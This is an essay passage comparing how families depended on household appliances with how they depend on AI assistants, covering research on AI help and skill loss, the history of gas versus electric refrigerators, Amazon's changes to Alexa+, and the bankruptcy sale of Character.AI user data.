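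Mending skills seem to have declined too, since people spend less time mending. Someone who can't darn a sock can buy a new pair, so the loss matters little as long as clothes are cheap.

Loss of skill is harder to judge in cooking. In *Trends in US home food preparation and consumption* (2013), Smith, Ng and Popkin found that the share of American women who cooked on a given day fell from 92% in the mid-1960s to 68% in 2007–08, while the share of men rose from 29% to 42%. These figures don't measure skill. Some people who had stopped cooking could probably still make a decent dinner, and many men must have learned to cook.

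This convenience may have harmed families' health. Cutler, Glaeser and Shapiro argued in *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003) that factory-prepared food contributed to weight gain by making it quick and easy to eat more often. They still thought most people had gained more from the time saved than they lost from the extra weight, though people who struggled to control their eating might be worse off. They attributed the weight gain to cheap, quick food, so even a good cook could gain weight this way.

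### What AI does to learning and judgement

Maheux, who worries about teenagers' social skills, also told Axios that the stakes are different when adults outsource a skill they already have. This is an expert's opinion, but experiments on other skills suggest the distinction is useful.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their notes and textbook, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group's chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. These students did 127% better in practice than those with only notes and a textbook, and about as well as them in the exam.

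Adults can miss out on learning in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not clearly faster at the tasks. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who let it write the code, although participants chose how to use it.

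Like the trials of AI tutors, these results suggest that AI harms learning mainly when it lets people finish a task without doing the part that teaches them.

There is less evidence about people who already have a skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If AI was the cause, even experts can get worse at something they stop doing unaided.

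None of these studies tested running a home. If his assistant stopped working, a father who has planned the family's meals for ten years could probably start again after a few poor dinners. His daughter may leave home without ever having planned a week's food on a budget. She could still learn, but she would have to do it when she already needed the skill.

Children don't need every skill their parents had, just as few people today need to know how to trim an oil lamp. The skills most worth protecting are those people need to learn other things, such as reading and arithmetic, and those they need to notice mistakes. For example, someone who can't estimate a grocery bill may not notice when an assistant has ordered ten times too much rice.

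### Why the refrigerator hums

In the 1920s, American families could buy two kinds of mechanical refrigerator. Compression machines used an electric compressor to pump coolant around the cabinet. Absorption machines used heat from a small gas flame to keep the coolant moving as it evaporated and condensed. They were almost silent because their only moving part was a thermostat or timer.

Cowan told the story of these machines in a chapter of *More Work for Mother* that many readers know as a separate essay. Its main point, according to Boing Boing's *How the refrigerator got its hum* (2012), is that plenty of "failed machines" worked perfectly well. The electric refrigerator won partly because of who was selling it. *Cool Styling Refrigerator Design in America 1930-1960* (Byrnes, 1990) explains that a report for General Electric recommended the compression machine, for which the company already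 had a patent, but not because it was the better system.

Time's *Business* names Frigidaire (owned by General Motors), Kelvinator and Westinghouse alongside General Electric as leaders in a boom that took production of electric refrigerators from 390,000 in 1927 to 965,000 about four years later. Electric utilities promoted the refrigerators to their customers because each one increased demand for power. The leading gas model was Servel's Electrolux. Parr (1997), a historian of household technology, calls Cowan's account a "justly famous parable" in which giant electrical and car manufacturers backed the winner, the electric refrigerator.

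The machines' merits and households' circumstances mattered too. Several Boing Boing readers objected that many homes had electricity but no gas line, and that absorption machines were slow to cool down again after someone left the door open. Cowan replied in the comments that the full-size gas models were "terrific machines", unlike the small portable ones that run on propane. Big companies were also interested in the design. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, admired a silent gas model at a trade show in 1926 but disliked its price, according to Time. Six years later Frigidaire was also making a refrigerator that ran on heat. We can't tell from this history which machine would have won if their backers had been equally rich.

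Families who had bought the losing design could keep using it. One Boing Boing reader wrote that their family's Servel had run for 60 years and outlasted three or four electric models. Spare parts must have become harder to find after Servel stopped making refrigerators, but nobody could remotely disable the ones already in kitchens.

### A new Alexa in an old speaker

Amazon can change the speakers people already own. In March 2025 it began introducing Alexa+, a more conversational version of its Alexa assistant that can carry out tasks. It later started installing Alexa+ automatically on Prime subscribers' devices. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reports that subscribers could not opt out in advance but could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Some complained about slow answers, advertisements and the new voices, and one missed having Kindle books read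 aloud.

Complaints on internet forums can't show how most owners felt. A Consumer Reports reviewer who had lived with Alexa+ since October called it a much better assistant, despite some odd glitches. But Martin Thalberg switched it off after a week, as he describes in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). He used his several Echo speakers for lights, timers, shopping lists and the radio, and thought Amazon had spoiled what already worked. An update that improves the assistant for people who want to chat can be a nuisance to those who just want to turn on the lights.

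Owners could reverse that change, but not the one Amazon made on 28 March 2025, when it ended an option that had kept voice recordings on the device instead of sending them to Amazon's computers. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon linked the decision to Alexa's new AI features. Users could still ask Amazon not to save their recordings, but those who did lost personalised features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025).

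In October 2026 Amazon also disabled the voice commands for the audio socket on four Echo models released between 2018 and 2020. The socket itself still works, and Amazon says few people used the commands. Keverenge (2026) points out in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* that Amazon did not explain why it had to remove them. The loss is trivial for most households, but a washing machine maker could not have removed the spin cycle from machines it had sold seven years earlier.

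Owners cannot see some of the changes a supplier makes. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon moved Alexa+ requests from Anthropic's Claude models towards its own to cut costs. The answers may not have got worse, but a family that had learned which questions Alexa+ answered reliably would not have known to check again.

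Amazon also has commercial reasons for wanting people to switch. Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month without a Prime membership, and EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* describes it as the company's hub for advertising on connected devices. Utilities that promoted electric refrigerators had a commercial motive too, but their customers could decide whether and when to buy one.

### The sale of Character.AI

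The chatbot service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. These included conversations that many users had probably thought were private. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to a court filing by state attorneys general quoted in Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

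The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer as the opening bid. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the bid only if the backer was disclosed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

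*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists the concerns of 42 attorneys general who objected to the terms of the sale. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to registered minors. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked, and could have resold the data. Character.AI had told users in that policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

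Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. It excluded under-18s' accounts and data from the transfer. Character.AI said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards, but did not mention whether the buyer would have to honour deletion requests.

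Excluding the minors' accounts answers one of the main objections, but children who gave a false age may still be in the data, and the AI models may still retain what they learned from the minors' conversations. Jones, who wanted the court to pause the sale, points out that models can retain personal information from their training data and that people can sometimes extract it. Destroying such models has a precedent. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy both data from children under 13 and the models built with it.

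When a chatbot service is sold, privacy and continuity conflict for adult users. A user attached to a character may want the new owner to have the full history, because without it the character would have no record of them, while a user who once confided in a chatbot about an eating disorder may want every word deleted. Letting each user decide before the data is transferred could respect both wishes.

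A supplier's control can also protect people. In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The change reached every registered minor, whereas the maker of a dangerous appliance has to find its customers and persuade them to return it.

### What an owner controlled

| | Owner of an early refrigerator or washing machine | User of an assistant that runs on a company's computers |
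|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old version | Possible until the machine broke | Possible only while the company supports it |
| Paying for it | A purchase price, then power and repairs | A subscription, advertising or both, on terms that can change |
| If the company fails | The machine kept working, though parts became scarce | The service stops unless someone buys it |
| Household data | The machine kept none | The company may store conversations and pass them to a buyer |
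| Changing brand | The new machine did the same job at once | The new assistant has to learn about the family again |

Appliance owners were never fully independent. A washing machine is useless without power and water, and before refrigerators, families with an icebox depended on the iceman. But the electricity company could not change how the machine washed, and it did not know what the family talked about.

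A family could regain much of this control by running an AI model on its own computer, where it could keep the same version for years and store its own records. The family would then have to maintain the system and might have to accept a less capable assistant.

### When dependence does harm

People depend on running water and electricity more than on any assistant, and very few want to live without them. Dependence on a good service is often just a sign that it is worth having. Cowan wrote that nobody who has washed a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to return to the scrubboard.

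Even so, blackouts can be costly. A Boing Boing reader in St. Louis described three citywide power cuts in two years. Each lasted several days, and people lost everything in their refrigerators. The reader's solution was a refrigerator that could also run on gas, rather than an icebox.

Dependence on a device becomes harmful when losing it, or having it changed, would do real damage and the family has no workable substitute. The risk is greater if the supplier can alter the terms and leaving is expensive. Dependence can also harm people who never chose the device if it drives out a service they relied on, and it can harm learners if the device does work they still need to practice. Piped water usually avoids most of these problems. The water company supplies the same thing every day, public authorities often regulate its prices, and children lose no important skill by turning on a tap.

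Many uses of an AI assistant are just as harmless. A parent who gets a packing list from a chatbot can write one by hand if the chatbot disappears. A family that keeps its only record of medicines, school contacts and bills in one company's assistant would be in trouble if the service closed suddenly. It could remove most of that risk by keeping a copy elsewhere. An AI companion is harder to back up. Someone emotionally dependent on one could save every conversation and still find, after the company was sold, that the new owner's version no longer talked the same way.
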